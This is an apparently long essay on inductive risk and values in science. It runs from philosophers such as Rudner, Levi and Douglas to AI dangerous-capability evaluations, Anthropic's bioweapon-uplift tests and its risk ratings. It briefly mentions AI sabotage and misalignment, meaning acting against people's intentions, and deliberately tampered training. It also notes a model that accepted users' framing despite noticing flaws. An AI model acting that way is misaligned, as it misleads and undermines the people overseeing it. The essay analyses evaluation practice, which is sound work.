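Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who states that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for the proposal. Jeffrey also admitted that the proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, and that it didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, print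 Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

Rudner's answer is persuasive up to a point. An estimator decides whether to publish a probability, and must judge when the work behind it is good enough. But that doesn't mean the number should rise with the stakes. Suppose an estimator thinks the evidence supports 0.5% and 2% equally well. The calibrated probability is the average, 1.25%. If the estimator "accepts" 2% because an underestimate would do more harm, and an official then applies a low threshold for the same reason, they have counted that harm twice. The stakes could justify spending another month on the evidence, or publishing both figures along with the average.

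Isaac Levi defended another way of keeping moral judgements out of science, in which scientists do accept hypotheses but use standards internal to science. In *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) describes Levi's 1960 argument that a person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, so accepting it is different from deciding to act on it. Levi agreed that scientists need a minimum probability for acceptance, but denied that it has to depend on their values or those of the people they serve. Audi applied a similar distinction to Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is safe and still refuse to support its general use, because the evidence is only just good enough for acceptance.

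Levi's approach keeps fear of the consequences from influencing a scientific finding, but such a finding gives officials little help with rare catastrophes. Audi mentions a lottery puzzle that shows why. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who accepts every hypothesis with a probability of at least 99.9% must accept that each ticket will lose, even though one will win. Similarly, an analyst who accepted "no epidemic this year" whenever its probability reached 99% could accept it every year for a century. If the true chance of an epidemic is 1% a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one in that time. An official deciding whether to stockpile vaccines needs to know about the 1% chance, which the finding "no epidemic this year" leaves out.

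### Three readings of the same rat livers

Jeffrey's doctor and vet receive a probability that a scientist has already worked out. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that scientists take inductive risks well before then, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. If so, officials can't make all the value judgements, because scientists have already made some of them.

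The main example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats various doses for two years and then looked for tumours. The study became central to regulating dioxin. Other pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 for the paper industry. The table gives the number of rats with liver tumours according to each reading.

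| Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose of dioxin, 54% of the rats had tumours according to the 1980 reading and 18% according to the 1990 one. The 1990 team had newer categories meant to make classification clearer, but its seven members still disagreed and resorted to majority votes. The lower counts led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

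Douglas argued that when a slide from a dioxin study is ambiguous, the pathologist should consider how bad each possible error would be. Classifying every borderline slide as cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, which could burden industry unnecessarily, while classifying them all as harmless may leave the public with too little protection. Officials who see only the totals can't weigh these errors for the pathologist.

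One remedy is to keep pathologists from knowing which rats received dioxin. Any tendency to call borderline slides cancerous would then affect every group, and if the groups had similar numbers of borderline slides, the difference between them would stay roughly the same. Douglas supports blinding where it works. But the two higher doses visibly damaged the rats' livers, so an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides. These groups also had the most borderline cases.

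Scientists also had to use their judgement to decide whether dioxin has a dose below which it causes no cancer. A study with 50 rats in each group can't detect a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. The researchers couldn't easily run a larger study, since even a two-year experiment with 200 rats cost about $3 million. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set acceptable levels of dioxin in the environment about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

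Douglas argues that values may affect how a scientist handles the risk of error but can't serve as evidence. "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument, as Douglas says, and it is just as bad with "fear" in place of "want". So the dioxin case doesn't support tripling a final probability just because the outcome would be terrible.

Even the influence that Douglas allows can distort an estimate. Suppose that of 50 slides, 10 show clear tumours, 30 are clearly harmless and 10 are borderline. If about 40% of borderline cases are cancerous, the best estimate is 14 tumours. A pathologist who fears underestimating the danger counts every borderline slide and reports 20, and a regulator who doesn't know this adds a safety margin on top. If the pathologist instead reports 10 clear and 10 borderline cases, the regulator can see how much the total depends on the borderline ones.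 Somebody still has to decide which slides are borderline, but a mistake in that decision does less damage than a hidden decision to count them all. Douglas's argument is therefore most convincing when a scientist has to answer yes or no.

### Choices in a test of an AI model

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities seldom use the term "inductive risk", but they face similar choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and that there is little guidance on how to use the results in a wider model of risk. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, starting with the design of the test.

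Evaluators first need a threat model, a description of who might attack, how, and with what help from AI. An AI model could be useless to a novice and valuable to a trained virologist, or the reverse, so the choice of attacker can determine the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example from cybersecurity, in which evaluators ask a model to find a weakness in some code. The model might look up the answer if it has internet access, but turning that access off may make the test unrealistic, because real attackers are usually online.

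Losses can legitimately influence which question an evaluator tests first, as long as they don't influence the answer. An evaluator with time for one test should probably examine whether an AI helps with pandemic viruses rather than with food poisoning, even if a food poisoning attack is more likely. But a forecaster who later reads a collection of such tests must remember that evaluators chose them for the severity of the attacks, so they aren't a fair sample of what would-be attackers try.

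Evaluators also have to choose what to compare a model with. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model's risks with those of standard tools such as internet search. It warns that comparing each new model with other available models can lead developers to accept steadily more dangerous ones. Suppose five successive models each raise novices' success rate on some task by 2 percentage points. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little to the last one, although the five models together added 10 points.

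Comparing a model with internet search fits the question of how much risk AI as a whole adds. That is a better reason to choose this baseline than fear of a miss, which might tempt an evaluator to choose it because it usually gives the larger number. For a company deciding whether to withhold a single model, the smaller number from a comparison with rival models is more relevant, since attackers could use one of those instead. Both numbers can be accurate, but an evaluator who uses one to answer the other question would overstate or understate the risk.

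If a test produces written plans or answers, experts have to grade them, and some will be borderline, as some of the rat livers were. Blinding can fail here too, because a grader may recognise AI-written text. Evaluators can have several experts grade each answer independently and publish how often they disagreed, so that forecasters know if, say, a third of the "satisfactory" answers split the graders.

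The hardest choice may be how much effort to put into getting good answers from the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from displaying it on a particular occasion. A model with the capability may still fail a test because the evaluators prompted it badly or didn't give it the right tools. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues.

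Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once will miss this capability 95% of the time, while one who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If overlooking the capability would be dangerous, it makes sense to run all 60 attempts. The extra attempts increase the test's sensitivity and should make the estimate more accurate. The evaluator should still report the success rate, which would be about three in 60. A novice who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one may get little benefit from a model that is right once in 20 attempts, so reporting only that the model can solve the problem could overstate how much it helps.

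Evaluators and policymakers also disagree about whether policymakers should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti's view with that of Miotti and Wasil. Righetti argued that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may answer biology questions and still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. That approach assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries.

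Losses are relevant to how much evidence a finding needs, which is Rudner's question about the drug. If a developer has to show that the risk is below 0.1% before release, and the evidence supports 0.5%, regulators can refuse permission without anyone claiming that the model is probably dangerous. Requiring such evidence doesn't guarantee that it will be good. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a developer who infers that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety tests as earlier models that people used safely for over a year. That inference depends on how well the tests cover what the new model can do, and old tests are likely to fall short for a more capable model.

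Evaluators often inherit a standard of evidence without considering the losses behind it. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) discusses scientists who apply conventions without reflection or use instruments whose workings they can't see, and suggests that the values involved may belong to institutions or to people who made the choices long ago. The 5% significance level is one such convention. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's advantage at growing cells just missed that level but would have counted as a finding at a 10% level. The advantage is 13.5 percentage points at either level, and a forecaster can use that figure and its uncertainty without deciding whether to call it a finding.

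When several cautious choices each raise the measured uplift, their effects multiply. Suppose an evaluator makes four decisions, about the threat model, the comparison group, the grading and the number of attempts, and the cautious option in each raises the measured uplift by half. Each choice may be easy to defend, but together they multiply the uplift by about five. A forecaster who treats the result as neutral evidence will then publish an inflated probability without intending to. This is a problem for the intermediate view, which holds that losses may affect how we handle evidence but not the final probability. To let the forecaster correct for the caution, the evaluator can also publish the less cautious results, or at least describe each choice.

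### Hedged and coarser reports

Later critics of Jeffrey argued that such corrections are often impossible. In 2010 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made this case about climate science. Researchers build climate models over decades and prioritize predicting some things, such as global temperature, over others, such as rainfall. These priorities partly reflect what people care about, and they affect where the models are accurate and therefore the probabilities that scientists calculate from them. Nobody can go back through thousands of small decisions to remove that influence.

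Something similar probably happens in research on AI and bioterrorism. Testing what AI models know is cheaper and easier than studying how many people want to start an epidemic, so forecasters have far more evidence about the models. Biddle and Winsberg's argument is a reason to distrust a precise probability, but not to raise it, because this imbalance could make estimates either too high or too low. In the same way, a climate model whose builders cared most about temperature could overstate or understate future rainfall.

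Steele (2012) argued in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments have to make value judgements because they must report their findings in a prescribed form. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. A scientist whose evidence points to somewhere between 85% and 95% has to choose between these terms, and could reasonably consider which error would be worse for the reader.

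The scale causes a bigger problem with rare events. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. Righetti's central estimates with and without AI help would both fall in that category, so the report would not show any effect of AI. An adviser who had to use this scale might be tempted to move the AI scenario up a category to make the change visible. It would be better to use a scale with finer divisions below 1%, or to give the numbers.

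Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) answers the critics by arguing that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions if they make uncertainties explicit and word their findings carefully, and it gives the IPCC as an example. A researcher using this approach could report the trial's estimate for a typical task with its full uncertainty range, and add that the participants used models from mid-2025, rather than conclude that AI does or doesn't help novices in the laboratory. People with very different fears about bioterrorism could all accept that statement.

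Wendy Parker, a philosopher of climate science, made a related reply to Biddle and Winsberg in 2014. She argued that scientists who are deeply uncertain shouldn't report precise probabilities, and that a coarser estimate is less sensitive to their choice of methods. Suppose one reasonable set of methods gives a probability of 0.6% and another gives 1.4%. An estimator who reports "between 0.5% and 1.5%" would give the same answer with either set. Values could still affect which methods the estimator considers reasonable, and a different choice could push the result outside the range, but this should happen less often than a precise estimate would change.

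A coarse report can be less useful for decisions. If a measure is worth taking only when the probability of an attack is above 1%, an official who hears "between 0.5% and 1.5%" still doesn't know whether to take it. If they ask for a single number, the estimator should give a weighted average, with the range beside it so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the methods. Someone who quotes only the top of the range inflates the estimate, even though the range was reported honestly.

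In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John replied to Betz that hedging doesn't remove the difficulty, because the IPCC still has to translate its claims. Translation can lose the hedge, as when the Engadget headline about Anthropic's misuse cases reported a possibility as a fact.

David Frank, in *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, takes a position between Jeffrey and the critics. He argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable when scientists' choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the resulting report. Frank thinks climate science doesn't meet these conditions. Forecasts of AI-enabled bioterrorism seem to be further from meeting both, because there are almost no past attacks to learn from and readers often confuse an alarming possibility with a high probability. Even if estimators can't remove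 every influence of values, they can still avoid deliberately adding one.

Other philosophers doubt the critics have shown that even that much influence is necessary. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel considered an ideal scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities and argued that the argument from inductive risk doesn't refute value-free science in the way its supporters suppose. Real estimators have less time and worse data than this scientist, so the result doesn't settle what they should do. But it suggests that the problem comes from limits on their methods and reporting, which they can sometimes reduce, rather than from probability itself.

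Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) object in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* that basing a standard of evidence on social values doesn't make it less arbitrary, because someone then has to justify the choice of values. An AI developer, a medical researcher and a public health official could all agree that losses matter and still demand different amounts of evidence. This objection is strong against letting one evaluator's values determine a finding for everyone, but weaker against a regulator who sets a standard publicly and is accountable for it, since we expect regulators to weigh losses.

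### Whether stakes change what we know

Some philosophers argue that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Suppose a cook remembers that a sauce contains no peanuts. If a guest merely dislikes peanuts, it seems fine for the cook to say "I know there are none in it". If the guest has a severe allergy, the same memory no longer seems good enough, and the cook should check the label. On this view, the cook may know in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

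Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, interpret the inductive-risk argument as applying to science the view that stakes help determine how much justification knowledge requires. If that view is right, social values could help determine when scientists have enough evidence. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject that conclusion and argue that judging whether evidence is enough for science is separate from judging whether it is enough for a practical decision.

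Even if pragmatic encroachment is true, it needn't affect probabilities. The cook could be 99% sure in both cases, and the stakes would determine whether 99% is enough for knowledge, or for serving the sauce. Similarly, an evaluator might say "we don't know that this model is safe" because an error would be so serious, while giving the same probability of danger they would give if an error were trivial. Readers may wrongly take "we don't know that it's safe" to imply "it is probably dangerous".

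Brad Armendt and Sarah Moss have taken the idea further. Armendt explored in 2010 whether the strength of a belief could depend on what is at stake, and Moss argued in 2018 that moral considerations can affect whether degrees of belief are justified, as well as full beliefs. Moss's view might make it harder to justify giving a low probability to a terrible event, but it could also make a high probability harder to justify, since acting on either number could do harm. A higher standard of justification is a reason to seek better evidence or give a wider range, but not to raise the estimate.

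Probability estimates that rose with the stakes would also lead to inconsistent bets. Suppose someone gives an event a 1% chance when $100 depends on it and a 5% chance when $1,000 does. They should be willing to pay $50 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens. They should also be willing to sell ten $100 tickets on the same event for $1 each. If the event happens, they collect $1,000 and pay out $1,000, and if it doesn't, they do neither. Either way, they have paid $50 and received $10, so they lose $40.

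A defender of stake-sensitive belief could reply that the allergic guest makes the cook think of new possibilities, such as a change of supplier. This often happens, and it can rightly change the cook's probability. But a change of supplier was just as likely when the other guest asked. The higher stakes gave the cook a reason to think harder, and thinking of the new possibility changed the probability.

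### When to keep looking

Everyone in this debate agrees that the cook should check the label. Higher stakes make further evidence more valuable, because a better decision prevents a larger loss. Jeffrey found this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno doubts that inquiry can ever succeed and Socrates answers that we will be better people if we try. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units and a failed inquiry loses 1, inquiry is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about one in a thousand. Socrates can therefore commit to inquiry without believing that it will probably succeed.

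The same calculation can show what a laboratory trial is worth. Suppose the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.2%, an epidemic would cause a loss of $12 trillion, and a safeguard costing $30 billion a year would halve the risk. The threshold for adopting the safeguard is an annual chance of 0.5%, so on present evidence the government shouldn't adopt it. Suppose also that a new trial has a 10% chance of producing an alarming result, which would raise the probability to 0.7%, the forecasters' figure in the survey by Parry and colleagues. The safeguard would then prevent an average loss of $42 billion a year, $12 billion more than it costs. If the trial is reassuring, the probability falls to about 0.14% and the decision doesn't change.

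The trial is therefore worth 10% of $12 billion, or $1.2 billion, for a single year's decision. The first such trial cost $1.9 million. Even if the chance of an alarming result were only 1%, the trial would be worth $120 million. If the epidemic's loss and the safeguard's cost were both ten times smaller, the threshold and the probability would stay the same, but the trial would be worth a tenth as much. In this example, the size of the loss affects how much the government should spend on evidence, but not the probability before or after the trial.

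Governments can also make the opposite mistake by demanding strong evidence before they act to gather any. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, arguing in part that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. The paper argues that delaying transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive because those rules would help produce it. Requiring developers to report test results costs much less than banning a model, so it has a lower action threshold, and officials can justify it while the probability of harm is still very uncertain.

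Running more tests can also produce a false finding if evaluators stop only when they see something alarming. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If there is no danger, an evaluator who repeats the test up to ten times and reports the first positive result has about a 40% chance of reporting one. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding on the number of tests in advance, or by publishing all the results and adjusting for the repetition. High stakes may well justify running ten tests instead of one, but the negative results still count as evidence.

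## Reading and writing "cannot rule out" findings

AI developers often sum up their tests for dangerous capabilities by reporting that they cannot rule something out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time, under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as a pandemic virus. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's reason, which was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic was reporting only that its tests had failed to show that the model was safe, though some readers will take the statement to mean that Opus 4 probably had the ability, or that an attack had become likely.

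### What the sentence leaves open

Evaluators can rule out a danger once the evidence makes it improbable enough. If they want to be at least 95% sure that a model is safe, "we cannot rule out that it is dangerous" means that they put the chance of danger above 5%. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether they put it at 6% or 96%. A colleague with the same evidence who wants to be only 90% sure would clear the model at 6%. How sure to be is a judgement about inductive risk, so it can properly depend on the losses. The losses therefore affect whether evaluators write the sentence.

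The finding also concerns only the help an AI model could give someone who asked for it. It doesn't change the other quantities in Righetti's model, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

### Danger as the default hypothesis

Researchers who test a new drug usually assume that it has no effect until the data show otherwise. AI developers who ask whether they can rule out a danger instead treat the model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to call it safe.

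The two presumptions can lead to opposite headlines from the same data because they differ on which side has to prove its case. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the range for how much AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task was 0.74 to 2.62. A researcher who starts from "AI doesn't help" can report that the trial found no significant benefit, while one who starts from "AI doubles the chance of success" can report that the trial couldn't rule out a doubling.

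When a model is presumed dangerous until shown otherwise, the result depends heavily on the test's power, meaning the chance that a harmless model will be cleared. Suppose that 20% of novices with only the internet complete a task in a trial. The evaluators will clear an AI model only if they can be 95% confident that it raises this share by less than 10 percentage points. For simplicity, assume that the model either gives no help or raises the share by exactly 10 points, and that before the trial the evaluators think there is a 20% chance of the 10-point increase.

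| People in each group | Chance of clearing a harmless model | Probability of danger if the trial clears the model | Probability of danger if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 6% | 23% |
| 80 | 47% | 3% | 31% |
| 200 | 80% | 2% | 55% |

With 20 people in each group, the trial fails to clear four out of five harmless models, so "we cannot rule out danger" is the expected result whether or not the model is dangerous. That finding should raise the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 23%. The same finding from a trial with 200 people in each group should raise it from 20% to 55%.

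Readers of such a finding should therefore ask which result would have cleared the model, and how often a harmless model would have produced that result. If no result could have cleared the model, the evaluators would have reached the same conclusion whatever the test showed, so a forecaster should ignore the finding.

### Claude Opus 4

The most relevant of Anthropic's tests on Opus 4 was a planning trial, which the company describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans.

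The participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that the added risk would be acceptable if the uplift was 2.8 times or less, as it was here, and significant if it was 5 times or more. The Opus 4 group's plans also had far fewer critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to defeat a plan, but they still had some.

The result was only just on that side. The internet group's average score was 25%, so the Opus 4 group's must have been about 63%. If the internet group had scored 22.6% instead, the ratio would have been 2.8. A few weaker plans in the internet group could have made that difference without any change in Opus 4's abilities.

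Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. Its *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gives the results of the planning trial and the other tests, which left the company unable to rule out the ASL-3 level of help. Anthropic acted cautiously without changing the measurement. If it had reported an uplift of 3 to justify its decision, the safeguards would have been the same, but anyone comparing Opus 4 with a later model that really scored 3 would have seen no increase. Reporting the measured 2.53 also lets a government apply a stricter or looser limit than 2.8.

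The new classifiers blocked only a narrow class of requests, so even a fairly low probability of harm could justify using them. Anthropic still didn't apply them to every model. Sonnet 4, which did less well on the tests, kept the ordinary safeguards, so the phrase "cannot rule out" did distinguish it from Opus 4.

Anthropic had also run a small trial in a real laboratory in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic tasks. It found no sign that Claude helped, but a trial that small could rule out almost nothing, and the company described it as weak evidence either way. The internet group did unexpectedly well, which suggested that practical know-how might be less of an obstacle than many people thought.

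In mid-2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quantified the same kind of uncertainty. Greenblatt thought it plausible, though not likely, that three models released without the strictest safeguards were already above the relevant capability thresholds. For OpenAI's o3, Greenblatt suggested a chance of about 35%, provided that testers got the best out of the model. The figure is rough, and Greenblatt acknowledged relying on other people for much of the biology.

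Even a rough number is much more useful than "cannot rule out". Assume, generously, that a model above the line would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, as the AI does in Righetti's scenario. A 35% chance of the capability then gives an annual probability of 0.15% + 0.35 × 0.85%, or about 0.45%. An official considering a safeguard with a threshold of 0.3% should adopt it, and one whose safeguard has a threshold of 0.6% should not. If the officials know only that the chance of the capability is above 5%, the annual probability could be anywhere from 0.19% to 1%, which is too wide a range to settle either decision.

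In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar approach to Anthropic's. As a precaution, it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A table of developers' ratings that recorded only "High" would omit that qualification.

### Known and novel weapons

By June 2026 Anthropic was applying two different burdens of proof to the same model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 also covers Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Only a few trusted partners have access to Mythos 5. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological capabilities into two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons with catastrophic potential, and CB-2 capabilities if it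 can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic used different burdens of proof for known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2). It found it hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5 passed the CB-1 threshold, but treated the model as if it did and said it would do so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it weighed the evidence on both sides and concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, though it called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border. If it had applied the CB-1 standard to CB-2, it would presumably have had to report that it couldn't rule out those capabilities either. A reader who sees only "CB-1: yes, CB-2: no" might wrongly assume that both results were reached by the same standard.

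The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have CB-2 capabilities came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that comparable work without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

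Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The estimated time saving depends on the graders' judgement, but it is so large that even a big error would leave a substantial benefit.

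On the other side, Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that experts considered new. It tended to accept a user's framing even when it had noticed flaws, and it gave overoptimistic designs that reviewers made it revise. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test any of the model's biological designs in practice, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. That uncertainty could support either verdict, depending on who has the burden of proof.

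Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 even though it had concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success. This concern led to the broad biology classifiers on Fable 5. As with Opus 4, the precaution didn't depend on a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

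*Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy as placing less emphasis on whether Anthropic can rule a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk. This suits decision-making, because a probability just below a threshold and one just above it call for nearly the same precautions, while a pass-or-fail verdict makes them look completely different.

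The change has a drawback for forecasters. Anthropic says in the Fable 5 card that when it already has adequate safeguards for a capability, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. This saves the company effort without changing its decision. But someone estimating the probability of bioterrorism needs to know what the model can do, including in case attackers steal it or another developer releases something similar without safeguards. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unrestricted model.

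In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduced a more capable pair of models under the same arrangement, with extra biology safeguards on the public version. The company again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. That conclusion is reasonable given the public evidence, but it still depended mainly on the opinions of a few experts. Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version to examine for other risks, such as the model acting autonomously. It disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, where an independent opinion would have been most useful.

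### Two ratings that rose in August 2026

Anthropic also rates the overall risk from its models in words. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk as "very low but not negligible" both for known chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by AI systems, which means acting against people's intentions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic later renamed the sabotage category misalignment in high-stakes settings. The August 2026 edition raised both ratings to "low", but for different reasons.

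The known-weapons rating rose after Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had no screening that could stop someone who wanted help with a known weapon. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the records of flagged conversations.

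Anthropic then used an AI model to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations containing information that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

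The search was reassuring about this gap, but Anthropic wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is worrying for the safeguards in general. In its February rating, Anthropic had assumed better coverage than it really had, so the evidence justifies the correction however bad an epidemic might be. Anthropic also changed its rating for February itself, from "very low" to "low". Precautions taken in August could not protect anyone in February, so changing the earlier rating makes sense only as a correction to an estimate.

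The misalignment rating is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. But The Next Web quotes Anthropic as adding that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". So Anthropic published a rating one step higher than it thought its arguments required. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic gave two reasons for the higher rating together, an "abundance of caution" and "increased uncertainty".

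Those two reasons, uncertainty and caution, affect a calibrated estimate differently. Suppose a company puts the risk at 0.1% if its safety argument is sound and at 3% if the argument has a serious flaw. If incidents during testing convince it that there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, it should raise its estimate to the weighted average, about 0.4%. Such uncertainty is evidence about the risk. Caution is a reason to add monitoring or delay a release, and raising the rating for it as well would inflate the rating. Since Anthropic named both reasons and used a single word for the result, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from each.

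Mowshowitz doubts that there was any inflation. In one part of its argument, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as somebody secretly tampering with a model's training, as "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so on this reading the argument never supported "very low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call the overall risk "medium". According to The Next Web, senior people inside Anthropic had also disagreed about whether to raise the rating.

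In an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess of the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These statements are compatible because the reviewers could think a catastrophe unlikely while having too little evidence to exclude it. Many readers of a "cannot rule out" finding overlook that possibility. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

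These changes are hard to measure because the ratings have no fixed meanings. The summary of Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 described the risk from misalignment as "low", but a later section called it "very low". The card also rated the risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", although it described the analysis as very similar to February's, which had produced a rating of "very low". Someone charting the ratings might therefore record an increase in June that Anthropic hadn't meant to announce. In August, Anthropic gave numerical ranges for parts of the novel-weapons threat, but a change from "very low" to "low" could still mean that the risk had doubled or that it had grown a hundredfold.

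### Errors in both directions

Critics disagree about whether these tests make AI look too dangerous or too safe. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight AI companies had published by June 2025. About 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were sets of questions that a computer could mark. AI models had improved so fast that they were close to the top score on nearly all the publicly described question sets.

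Ho and Berg, like Righetti, regard a low score on such a test as reassuring but a high one as ambiguous. Question sets could therefore rule out danger from the weak models of 2023, but they can almost never do so for a strong model, even one that is harmless in practice. On the virology troubleshooting test, human experts averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and Mythos 5 scored 56%. A developer who relied on that test could only ever report being unable to rule out the danger.

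Sceptics also object that written tests don't measure hand skills and barely address the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory or building one unnoticed. If these are the main obstacles, high scores make AI look more dangerous than it is. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of hand skills, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories. They found no strong evidence in the tests that AI could enable amateurs to develop a weapon, but concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4. The two conclusions are consistent if the threshold for applying safeguards is low.

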